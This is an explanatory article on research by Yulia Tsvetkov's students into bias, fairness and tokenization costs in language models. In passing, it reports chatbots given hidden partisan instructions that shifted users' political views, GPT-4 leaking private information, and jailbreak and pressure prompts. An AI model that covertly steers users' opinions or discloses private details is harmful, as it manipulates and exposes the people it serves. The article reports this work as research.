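# Yulia Tsvetkov's students and their influence on NLP ethics and fairness research

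## The research group, its members and where they went

Yulia Tsvetkov is an associate professor at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering. She works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and leads a research group called TsvetShop. Since the late 2010s, she and her students have studied how language technology treats different groups of people. They have looked for stereotypes in the text that computers learn from, languages and dialects that software handles badly, and flaws in how chatbots answer or decline to answer. Several of the students now run their own laboratories or work at large AI companies, where they can spread the group's ideas to the wider field.

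Tsvetkov finished her PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2016 and was then a postdoc in the Stanford NLP Group, according to her University of Washington page. She returned to Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute as an assistant professor for four years, then moved to the University of Washington in July 2021, according to the Allen School's *NLP for all* (2022). She still has an adjunct post at Carnegie Mellon. Her early papers deal largely with what passes between languages, such as borrowed words and metaphor. In 2017 she co-wrote a paper on language identification, or determining which language a text is in, whose title includes the words "socially equitable". Her interest in fairness seems to have grown out of this multilingual work.

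Tsvetkov's stated goal is to extend language technology "beyond individual populations and across language and culture boundaries". In 2022 she told the Allen School that "many speakers of diverse language varieties are not well-served by existing tools". She pointed out that models had learned mostly from one dialect of English, while the world has more than 6,000 other languages. The goal is broad, and many of the group's papers, such as those on summarizing documents or solving graph problems, have no obvious connection to ethics.

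### Some terms

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and answer questions. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model predicts tokens across a broad collection of text and is adjusted when its predictions are wrong. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. A downstream task is the practical job the model is then used for, such as detecting hate speech.

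Suppose a company wants to filter abusive comments from its website. It fine-tunes a pretrained model on a few thousand comments that people have marked as abusive or harmless. The resulting filter keeps whatever the model learned in pretraining, so it may catch insults to one religion and miss insults to another, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

Fairness in this field means that a system works equally well for different groups of people and that the text it produces treats those groups equally well. For example, a translation program can describe Yoruba speakers respectfully but still work too poorly for them to use.

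### Who trained there

In October 2025 TsvetShop listed nine PhD students and one postdoc, and five of the ten had a second advisor. The nine people below, some of whom had left by then, wrote much of the group's work on bias, fairness across languages and how models behave.

| Person | Role in the group | Co-advisor | Other and later posts | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anjalie Field | PhD student, Carnegie Mellon, to 2022 | None listed | Postdoc at Stanford; assistant professor at Johns Hopkins | August 2025 |
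| Sachin Kumar | PhD student, Carnegie Mellon, 2017–2023 | None listed | Postdoc at the Allen Institute for AI; assistant professor at Ohio State since August 2024 | December 2025 |
| Chan Young Park | PhD student, Carnegie Mellon, 2018–2024 | None listed | Postdoc at Washington; Microsoft Research; assistant professor at UT Austin, with a start date of fall 2026 | Before fall 2026 |
| Vidhisha Balachandran | PhD student | None listed | Microsoft, evaluation of reasoning models | Undated; papers with the group to 2025 |
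| Xiaochuang Han | PhD student, Washington | None listed | Meta, text and video generation | October 2025 for the role in the group; Meta post undated |
| Shangbin Feng | PhD student, Washington | None listed | No later post known | Winter 2025–26 |
| Orevaoghene Ahia | PhD student, Washington | Noah A. Smith | No later post known | October 2025 |
| Melanie Sclar | PhD student, Washington, since 2021 | Yejin Choi | Visiting researcher at Meta, 2023–2025 | Late 2025 |
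| Niloofar Mireshghallah | Postdoc, Washington, 2023–2025 | Yejin Choi | Meta; humans&; assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, with a start date of fall 2026 | Early 2026 |

Some of these details will be out of date by now. Feng was still a doctoral student in December 2025, when, according to the Allen School, NVIDIA chose him as a 2026 graduate fellow. Sclar's résumé from late 2025 lists a dissertation title, so she was probably close to finishing. Ahia, whom Tsvetkov and Smith advise jointly, worked as a research engineer at the company InstaDeep before starting the doctorate. In early 2026 Mireshghallah was on the technical staff of humans&, an AI company, and expected to start at Carnegie Mellon that fall. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists her as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon.

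Tsvetkov may not deserve credit for everything her students do, partly because some have co-advisors. Choi and Smith both lead large bodies of NLP research in Seattle, and a student with two advisors picks up habits from each. Several people also arrived with their subjects already chosen. Feng was writing about detecting political perspectives in news articles in 2021, two years before he and Tsvetkov published their prize-winning paper on political bias in language models. Sclar began working on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, before her doctorate, during a 2021 internship at Carnegie Mellon with Yonatan Bisk and Graham Neubig. Mireshghallah had worked largely on privacy during her PhD at UC San Diego, so if anything, she brought that topic to the group.

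Field, Kumar and Park all did their doctorates at Carnegie Mellon with Tsvetkov as their only advisor on record, and all three took faculty jobs.

### Laboratories of their own

Field has had the most time to build her own research group. After finishing her PhD in 2022, she worked at Stanford with the linguist Dan Jurafsky and the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt, and planned to use the fellowship to study disparities in the language of government services. She then moved to Johns Hopkins University, where the Field Lab combines NLP, social science and ethics and aims to reduce harm from technologies that affect society. Three PhD students and a postdoc joined the lab in August 2025, giving it five PhD students and two master's students. Three of its master's graduates have gone to Amazon, American Express and Google.

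The lab's aim sounds a lot like Tsvetkov's, but its papers have moved further from her work. Of the eight it lists for 2024 and 2025, two deal with synthetic text, which replaces real records so that researchers can work without exposing anyone's private details. Two concern tools for astronomers. Another, with Jurafsky as a co-author, builds a dataset from police body-camera footage and appears to have grown out of work at Stanford. Tsvetkov is a co-author of only one, a comparison with Park of how Wikipedia portrays LGBT people in different languages. It continues a line of research that Field and Park began as students.

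Kumar's research has stayed closer to Tsvetkov's. He writes that he wants to build "language technologies that work for all people", nearly Tsvetkov's own phrase. At Ohio State he works on models that serve written and spoken languages equitably, adding new languages to existing models, adapting models to different users' preferences, and tests that reflect what people need from a system. His 2025 work includes research on how models divide text into tokens, a problem he had studied with Ahia as a student, and a set of tests for models that process audio. He also helped organize a workshop on tokenization that year. He wrote *ComPO*, a 2025 paper on fitting a model to the preferences of particular communities, with Park, Tsvetkov and two Seattle colleagues.

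Park's own group is too new to judge. UT Austin's School of Information hired her to work on how AI systems understand the social context of language and on models that adapt to the person using them. Before that, she was at Microsoft Research. Mireshghallah's appointment at Carnegie Mellon is in both Engineering and Public Policy and the Language Technologies Institute, which Tsvetkov left in 2021 and where Tsvetkov is still an adjunct.

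### Courses, tutorials and a survey

A lecture can reach a few hundred people, far more than the handful a researcher can advise in a year. In March 2024, Mireshghallah gave a guest lecture on privacy and models' tendency to memorize their training text for Computational Ethics in NLP, a course at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute. She gave the same lecture to students of computer security and AI ethics at Washington a month later, and in January 2025 she spoke to a computational ethics class at UCLA about privacy and copyright. Kumar lectured on the societal harms of language models at KAIST in South Korea in March 2024.

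The most deliberate attempt to teach the subject to other researchers began in April 2022, when Kumar gave a tutorial at The Web Conference on reducing the societal harms of large language models. That October he posted a survey on the same theme, *Language Generation Models Can Cause Harm: So What Can We Do About It?*, with Balachandran, the PhD student Lucille Njoo, the collaborator Antonios Anastasopoulos, and Tsvetkov. As its title suggests, the survey focused on remedies, while many papers at the time only listed dangers. Balachandran presented it in Croatia in May 2023 at EACL, the European conference of the field's main professional association. At the end of that year, Kumar co-taught another tutorial on reducing harms at EMNLP, one of the largest NLP conferences, in Singapore.

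A tutorial's influence is hard to trace. A paper that uses a method from the survey may cite the survey, but a researcher who attended the tutorial in Singapore and later tested a model differently because of it will usually not say so.

### Funders and the word "safety"

Tsvetkov's group, TsvetShop, has called its subject ethics for most of its history. It thanks the usual sponsors of American computer science, including the National Science Foundation, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Adobe, and the military and intelligence research agencies DARPA and IARPA. More recently, AI safety funders have also begun supporting its members.

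The clearest example is Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy with a programme called Science of Trustworthy AI. Its grantees include Kumar and Park. In its 2026 call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences said the programme supports technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced AI systems. It offered grants lasting one to three years, some of up to $1 million and larger ones that could reach $5 million or more. The research agenda covers models that learn the wrong goals, better ways of measuring and changing what models learn, and oversight of systems more capable than people.

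Very little of that resembles Kumar's or Park's published interests. Schmidt Sciences' biographies describe Kumar as working on inclusive multilingual systems and Park on socially intelligent and equitable ones, but give no project or amount for either award. The most likely overlap is measurement. The 2026 call warns applicants against tests presented without an argument that they measure what they are supposed to, a problem familiar to people who have spent years trying to measure bias in models. But this is a guess about why the philanthropy chose them, and the grants don't show that fairness research has become safety research.

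Field received a different Schmidt Sciences award, an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, in 2024. Schmidt Sciences describes her work in terms of discrimination, propaganda and ethics. Tsvetkov belongs to its Humanities and AI Virtual Institute. Her Schmidt Sciences biography gives her group's field as "AI ethics and safety", while her University of Washington biography gives only "AI ethics". OpenAI awarded Han a Superalignment Fellowship, part of a program for research on controlling AI systems more capable than humans.

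Mireshghallah has gone furthest in adopting the language of safety, and in her case it fits the work. She starts from contextual integrity, the theory that a disclosure violates privacy when it moves information from the setting where someone shared it to one where they would not expect to find it. While at Washington, she, Tsvetkov, Choi and others built ConfAIde, a test for such violations. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, revealed private information in 39% of cases where people would have kept quiet. She later helped test models that remember a user between sessions. The violation rate rose from 0.1% with one task to 9.6% with 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers also had the models answer repeatedly. In a statement on existential safety for the Future of Life Institute, Mireshghallah connects these failures to her upbringing in Iran, where state surveillance is part of daily life.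 She also has an OpenAI grant to study how chatbots can feed users' delusions.

Being in the same place matters here too. *WildTeaming*, a 2024 paper on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules), lists Kumar, Mireshghallah and Choi among its authors, but not Tsvetkov.

### Who moved on

Some of the group's best-known graduates no longer work on fairness, and it may never have been their main subject. Han published with Tsvetkov in 2020 on detecting veiled toxicity, meaning insults that contain no obviously offensive words. By 2023 he was lead author of a paper on diffusion language models, which generate text by refining random noise in steps, and his work at Meta on text and video generation follows from that. Balachandran now evaluates reasoning models at Microsoft. She co-wrote the harms survey, but most of her papers with the group were about whether machine-written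 summaries are true and whether a model's decisions can be explained, so her current work is less of a change than it seems. Sclar spent her two years at Meta on theory of mind and modelling people's preferences. One resulting paper, *PrefPalette*, has Stella Li, another of Tsvetkov's students, as first author.

The group has also moved away from research on bias. In 2019 its list included papers on microaggressions, racial stereotypes in word representations and the portrayal of people in #MeToo stories. None of the six papers that TsvetShop lists for 2025 has bias or discrimination in its title. They cover theory of mind, learning from wrong answers, fact-checking, personalization, memorization and abstention, in which a model declines to answer when it is unlikely to be right. Tsvetkov's own page also lists a paper on how biased AI can sway political decisions, so work on bias has not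 stopped.

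## Measuring social and political bias

Tsvetkov's students have mostly studied bias in the same way. They pick one social attribute, such as the gender of the person an article describes or the political leaning of a model's training text. They vary that attribute while keeping everything else as similar as they can, which is the hardest part. Then they look for a difference with practical consequences, such as a search program missing a name.

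### Comparing like with like on Wikipedia

In a direct comparison of Wikipedia biographies, the words most typical of men's articles include "season", "League" and "club". Wikipedia has more articles about male athletes than female athletes, so the comparison partly measures a difference in jobs rather than in how the articles describe men and women.

Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, avoided this problem by matching each article with a similar one before comparing the groups. They might match an article about an American actress with one about an American actor, for example. They matched articles using the category labels that editors attach, and gave rare labels more weight because two "American short story writers" have more in common than two "Living people". After matching, words like "himself" and "wife" replaced the sports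 words at the top of the men's list.

Matching can even reverse a result. Before matching, articles about Asian Americans averaged 738 words, compared with 711 for articles about Americans with no racial label. After matching, they averaged 792 words, compared with 854 for the articles they were matched with. Articles about African Americans also appeared much longer before matching, but that difference disappeared afterward. Articles about cisgender women averaged 669 words, compared with 792 for their matched articles.

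These gaps could come from Wikipedia's editors or from the society they write about, and comparing languages helps a little to distinguish the two. In Spanish, articles about African Americans averaged 660 words, against 824 for the articles they were matched with, while the English articles about the same people showed no significant gap. The people's lives are the same in both languages, so the Spanish gap probably comes from Wikipedia itself.

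### Case notes in child protection

Most tests of bias use public text or invented examples. *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (Field, Coston and colleagues, 2023) instead uses 3.1 million notes, provided by an unnamed US county, that caseworkers and others wrote about families over roughly a decade. At least 26 jurisdictions have considered or used AI tools in child protection decisions, according to Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (2025).

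The clearest disparity was in named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people in text. Field and colleagues ran four ready-made programs on the notes, and all four missed a larger share of Black clients' names than of white clients', by 1.1 to 11.3 percentage points. The gap was widest for spaCy, a popular free program, which found 61.5% of Black clients' first names in case notes and 72.8% of white clients'. The programs tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious".

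Errors in this clerical task could harm children. When a court orders a child's removal from home, a caseworker could use such a program to search years of notes for a grandmother or an aunt who might take the child in. If the program misses Black relatives more often than others, more Black children could be placed with strangers.

Field and colleagues also tested coreference resolution, which identifies words that refer to the same person or thing, such as "the mother" and "she". They found no significant racial difference, but their 200 hand-labelled notes were too few to detect a small difference.

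The third test, on risk prediction, is harder to interpret. The county already had a tool that scored each report of maltreatment from 1 to 20, reflecting the chance that authorities would remove the child within two years. Field and colleagues built one model from the same structured records and another that also used words from the notes. They treated the highest-scoring quarter of cases as flagged. Across the full test set, adding the notes shrank the racial gap in false alarms, meaning flagged children who stayed at home, from 1.09 points to 0.35. Field and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that the notes worsened racial bias.

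However, only 4,133 of the 14,417 test cases had any notes. Among those, the gap in false alarm rates grew from 2.72 points to 6.17, with Black children having the higher rate. The false alarm rate for everyone in this group also rose, from 32% to 40%, because the model treated the mere existence of notes as a sign of risk, though it missed fewer children whom authorities later removed. The reassuring overall result therefore depends heavily on families with no notes.

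### From partisan text to a model's mistakes

The group's best-known study of bias, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), traced political slant from training text into language models and then into the models' errors. It examined 14 models, from Google's BERT (2018) to GPT-4. All are now obsolete, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

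Feng and colleagues measured political leaning with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". People choose one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers produce an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, each between -10 and 10.

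Feng and colleagues tested models like BERT, which can fill in a blank but can't hold a conversation, by having them complete "I ___ with this statement" and comparing the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". Models that write text gave ten open-ended answers to each statement, and a second program classified each answer as agreeing or disagreeing. In a manual check, the program correctly classified about 97% of the answers that took a clear position.

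The 14 models fell in all four quadrants of the political compass. BERT and its variants were generally more authoritarian than OpenAI's GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because the earlier models were trained more on books and the later ones more on web text, which tends to be more liberal. This is only a guess, since the models also differed in many other ways.

The next experiment was much better controlled. Feng and colleagues continued the pretraining of two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of about the same size. The collections covered left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news sites and the discussion site Reddit. The researchers first filtered out hateful posts so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (moderately authoritarian) to -3.03 (moderately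 libertarian). Most of the other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model to an extreme.

Finally, they fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions started from the same model and got the same fine-tuning data, so only the partisan text differed. Overall accuracy on one of the two hate speech datasets stayed between 88.3% and 88.8%. Accuracy in detecting misinformation fell from 88.8% for the original model to 86.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts.

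The differences are easier to see in the scores for hate speech against particular groups.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
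| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Left-leaning versions did better at detecting hate against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues report that right-leaning versions tended to do better for men and white people, but the results for men are inconsistent. The version trained on right-leaning news was the best of the four at detecting hate against men, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit was the worst. Most gaps are between one and three points, and Feng and colleagues give no margins of error for the group scores, so some gaps may be noise.

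In misinformation detection, the versions were stricter with the opposing political side. Both right-leaning versions classified a false statement about Donald Trump and a crime epidemic as true, while both left-leaning versions classified it as false. The results were reversed for a false statement about Bernie Sanders and water prices in Flint, Michigan.

Feng and colleagues also tried combining the partisan versions instead of looking for a neutral one. The combination scored 90.9% on misinformation detection, against 88.6% for the best single version. It takes more compute to run, and a person may have to settle disagreements, but the idea is appealing because it makes use of the differences between the models.

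### Can a questionnaire measure a model's politics?

The Political Compass is the weakest part of this work. People don't usually give chatbots multiple-choice surveys, and a model's answers may depend heavily on how a researcher asks. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten models. When the researchers presented the four options without insisting on a choice, four of the models never gave a valid answer, and even the model with the fewest invalid answers gave them for about a quarter of the statements. The models usually responded that they had no opinions, and often argued both sides.

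Some prompts in this experiment pressured the model to answer by warning that the user would lose their job if it didn't pick an option. GPT-4 still almost never picked one. If a model takes a side only under that sort of pressure, its choice may reveal little about how it responds to ordinary users.

Small changes of wording also changed the models' answers. Röttger and colleagues tested two of the models with ten wordings of the question, such as asking for their "opinion" or their "view". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Each model's overall position shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the questionnaire's 2020 chart.

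Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Feng and colleagues. Of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, Feng's was one of only two that let models answer freely, and one of only three that tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. But GPT-3.5, the most stable model in Feng's check, was one of the two whose positions later shifted across the chart. The settings differed, so the results don't directly conflict, but it's hard to put much trust in any exact position.

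The general direction of the models' political lean seems more robust. Both models whose positions shifted in Röttger and colleagues' tests stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the Political Compass and cites Feng and colleagues as a precedent. It acknowledges that fixed answer choices lose nuance, and defends the test partly by citing research in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires.

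The hate speech and misinformation tests don't depend on the questionnaire. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one model on different partisan text and found that the copies made different mistakes. Even if the compass scores were meaningless, this would still show that partisan training text can change a filter's errors, although the changes are small. The objection does mostly undermine the claim that a particular chatbot sits at a particular spot on a political map.

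### Do biased models change people's minds?

A chatbot's political bias matters more if its users adopt it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each person talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Fisher and colleagues checked the three versions with Feng's method. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the statements, while the partisan versions almost always took one.

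In the first task, people gave their opinions on obscure topics before and after discussing them with the chatbot. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of shifting to the right as Democrats who talked to the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version raised those odds about fourfold for both parties.

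The liberal version had no measurable extra effect on liberal topics. Fisher and colleagues suggest this was because the neutral version had already moved people to the left. The conservative version also did not move Republicans on conservative topics, perhaps because they already agreed.

In the second task, each person played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The largest shifts in the budget results came from people talking to a model with opposing politics, although Fisher and colleagues write that people moved more when a model shared their politics.

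About 54% of the people with a partisan chatbot recognized that it was biased, but they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from recognizing the bias. People who said they knew more about AI than average were slightly harder to sway on some questions, but this was only a correlation.

Fisher and colleagues told these chatbots to be partisan, even on the specific topics, so the experiment shows what a deliberately slanted chatbot can do. The milder leanings that models pick up from their training text may have much less effect. The conversations were short, averaging five messages, and the researchers didn't check whether the new opinions lasted.

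### Tests by AI companies

By late 2025, AI companies were publishing political bias tests of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. Another model grades the answers for faults such as presenting opinions as the model's own, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that angry liberal questions produced more bias in its models than angry conservative ones did.

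OpenAI criticizes questionnaires like the Political Compass for covering only a small part of everyday use, much as Röttger and colleagues did. It doesn't cite Feng and colleagues.

Anthropic followed in November, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Its test uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides. One pair in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, then that the Act weakens it. If the first answer is three detailed paragraphs and the second is a few bullet points, the model is favouring a side. This is close to the group's method, since the topic stays fixed and only the politics changes. But paired comparisons are much older than language models, so the resemblance doesn't show that Anthropic got the idea from Tsvetkov's students.

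Both companies use models to grade models, which adds a source of error. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pleasant, neutral reply that didn't do what the user had asked. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that researchers don't agree on how to define or measure political bias.

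### How people ask

Field has since shifted from studying the people described in texts to studying the people who use models. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, August 2026) examines whether chatbots give worse help to people who write in ways more common among women. According to earlier linguistic research, women use more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and words like "we" and "our".

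Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests for help with workplace writing: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request twice, once with more of these features and once in a blunter style more common among men. They then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and compared the replies.

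The women's style generally produced plainer text, with shorter words and easier sentences. The effect was strongest for emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies were also less formal. On a measure that compares noun-like words with verb-like ones, they scored 60.2 against 63.1 for emails and 66.0 against 67.7 for job applications. For resignation letters, the paper gives two conflicting results, one statistically significant and one not.

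According to the abstract, women's style also gets shorter replies, but the paper's main results barely support this. Of the 12 combinations of model and document type, only GPT-4's emails showed a significant difference in word count. A follow-up experiment found no significant difference in length for any document type.

That follow-up added a line telling the model to sign off with a common male or female name. The names had no significant effect on the replies, but the writing style again changed their complexity. In job applications, the women's style lowered the average reading level by a little under half a school grade, which an employer might not notice. When GPT-4 compared 103 pairs of documents, it rated the author of the men's-style version more competent in 25 pairs, the author of the women's-style version more competent in 11, and the two equal in 67.

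Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat writing style as a proxy for gender. The null result for names is some evidence against this, because a model reacting to gender should presumably react to "Jennifer" as well. A simpler possibility is that models respond to hedging and chattiness regardless of the writer's gender. That would still disadvantage women if they write this way more often, but the remedy would be different.

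The models could also just be copying the style of the request. To test this, Van Koevering and Field measured how well each property of a request predicted the same property of the reply. The best predictor, the number of different words in job application requests, explained 34% of the variation, and most explained far less. The women's-style requests contained at least seven times as much politeness as the men's, yet the replies were no more polite, which is the best evidence against simple copying. Some features did carry over. Emails written in reply to the women's style averaged about 1.5 hedges, compared with 1.0 for the men's.

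A bigger problem is that the rewriting changed more than gendered style. When people rated how real the requests seemed on a five-point scale, the men's versions scored 4.33, almost the same as genuine requests, and the women's versions 3.35. One request for a sailing instructor's cover letter became a rambling paragraph that ended, "It's our responsibility to make her stand out, after all." A model might answer that differently because it's odd, whatever gender it suggests. Requests actually written by women and men would be a fairer test, even if they were harder to match.

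The models are another weakness. All four date from 2023 or 2024, and two are small enough to run on a laptop, so the results may not hold for the chatbots people use at work in late 2026.

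## Why some languages cost more to process

Some unfairness arises in tokenization, before a language model generates any text. A tokenizer usually needs more tokens for a sentence in Telugu or Khmer than for the same sentence in English. Because companies charge by the token, speakers of those languages pay more for the same request. Ahia and Kumar have worked on this problem since 2023, first measuring it and then trying to fix it.

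### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most language models use byte-level byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. The tokenizer's vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program then finds the two neighbouring items that appear together most often in a large collection of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new item, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. In English text, "t" and "h" might merge into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". By the end, most common English words are single tokens.

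A language that is rare in the training text gets few of these merges, so its words stay in small pieces. Many non-Latin scripts also need more bytes per character before any merging. An ordinary Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Telugu character three.

Suppose a message takes 20 tokens in English and 80 in another language. At the same price per token, the second version costs four times as much. It also uses four times as much of the model's input limit, so a model that can handle 4,000 tokens at once could take in 200 such messages in English but only 50 in the other language.

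### The 2023 cost study

In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia, Kumar and colleagues measured these differences in 22 languages. They tested a commercial system, ChatGPT, and an open model, BLOOMZ. For translations of the same sentences, ChatGPT's tokenizer needed up to five times as many tokens in languages such as Telugu and Georgian as in languages written in the Latin script. Summarizing news articles in Telugu or Amharic cost up to four times as much as in English.

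Training tokenizers on more text in the neglected languages probably isn't enough to close the gaps. When Ahia and colleagues tested this by training new tokenizers on the same content in each script, the gaps shrank with larger vocabularies but didn't disappear.

The evidence on answer quality is less direct. ChatGPT's input limit was then 4,096 tokens, so most of the Telugu and Amharic news articles left no room for even one worked example. Such examples improved ChatGPT's answers in most languages where they fit, so Telugu and Amharic speakers probably got worse answers without them. But the examples didn't help BLOOMZ, and input limits of 128,000 tokens are now common.

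The study also compared costs with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person. Languages from less developed countries tended to cost more, with correlations between -0.41 and -0.60. Ahia and colleagues call this a double unfairness because, they say, speakers of these languages also get worse results. The evidence for worse results is mixed. Quality rose with development in fact-checking, fell with it in one summarization test, and rose or fell with it in another, depending on the statistic.

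Aleksandar Petrov and three colleagues found the same disparity independently. Their paper, *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, appeared in May 2023, the same month as the cost study. According to a summary in *Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026), they found that GPT-4's tokenizer used 2.5 times as many tokens for Vietnamese as for English, 11.7 times as many for Burmese, and about 15 times as many for the worst-off language. Judit Ács had already found in 2019 that Indo-European languages dominated the vocabulary of one of Google's multilingual models. Later studies, such as *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) and *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), cite both 2023 papers, so Tsvetkov's group deserves only part of the credit for drawing attention to the problem.

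### Token counts in 2026

Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap for some languages. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted the tokens in translations of the same English news articles. The table shows how many tokens each tokenizer used per English token.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5 models) | Google Gemma 3 | Alibaba Qwen3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
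| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

In 2023, most of the Indian languages in the cost study cost nearly five times as much as English on ChatGPT. Hindi now takes only 1.61 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's newer tokenizer, so companies can fix much of the gap. Khmer speakers have benefited less, especially with Mistral's tokenizer.

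Wolof, a West African language with little text online, does better than Khmer on all four tokenizers, probably because it uses the Latin alphabet. But the alphabet isn't the only factor, since Maltese also uses it and takes about 3.1 tokens per word, compared with 1.2 for English, according to *The African Language Tax* (2026).

Serval is promoting his own French tokenizer, but most of these tokenizers are public, so anyone can check his counts. He also found that Anthropic's latest Claude tokenizer uses about 84,000 tokens for the English articles, while the others use 52,000 to 54,000. A low price per token can therefore be misleading, even in English.

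### MAGNET

One remedy is to drop the fixed vocabulary and have the model learn where to cut. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *MAGNET*, built a model that does this in four steps:

1. A small network reads the text as bytes and estimates, for each byte, the probability that a segment should end there.
2. The model turns these probabilities into definite cuts, then averages its representations of the bytes in each segment into one unit, which acts as a token.
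3. The main part of the language model processes this shorter sequence.
4. Another small network turns the results back into bytes, so the model can write.

Without some constraint, the first network could cut after every byte. Earlier models of this kind therefore had a target, such as one cut for every five bytes, and training penalized them for cutting more or less often than that. But they used the same target for every language. Ahia and colleagues give the example of a sentence that takes 43 bytes in English and 148 in Telugu. At one cut per five bytes, that makes about 9 segments in English and 30 in Telugu.

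MAGNET instead has a separate cutting network for each script, each with its own target. In the version designed to produce whole words, the targets come from average word length, which is about 5 bytes in English, 10 in Russian and 20 in Telugu. At one cut per 20 bytes, the Telugu sentence has about 7 segments.

In tests on nine languages, the MAGNET versions with the strongest compression used nearly five times fewer tokens for Hindi, Bengali and Telugu than standard tokenizers did. MAGNET's best scores also matched or beat those of a slower model that processes every byte separately, but the versions that saved the most tokens did not score best. On question answering, the version with the least compression scored 44.6, the same as the slower model, and the whole-word version scored 41.1. Scores for the Indian languages, which had the most to gain from compression, fell by about 5% on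 average as compression increased, while scores for languages in Latin and Cyrillic scripts barely changed.

### FlexiTokens

MAGNET has no cutting network for scripts absent from its pretraining data, and its targets can't adapt to a new subject such as medicine. Owodunni, Ahia and Kumar (2025) tried to solve both problems in *FLEXITOKENS*. Tsvetkov isn't an author of this paper, which came mainly from Kumar's new group at Ohio State.

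FlexiTokens uses one cutting network for all scripts and replaces the exact target with a range. If *r* is the number of cuts per byte, the penalty in training is:

max(*r* − *a*, 0) + max(*b* − *r*, 0)

Here *a* is the highest allowed rate and *b* is the lowest. The penalty is zero between them, so the network can cut a passage of medical terms differently from a casual message. Each language has its own range, which depends on how many bytes it takes to express the same content as English. The lower limit is necessary because the model soon stopped cutting at all when Owodunni and colleagues simply rewarded it for making fewer cuts.

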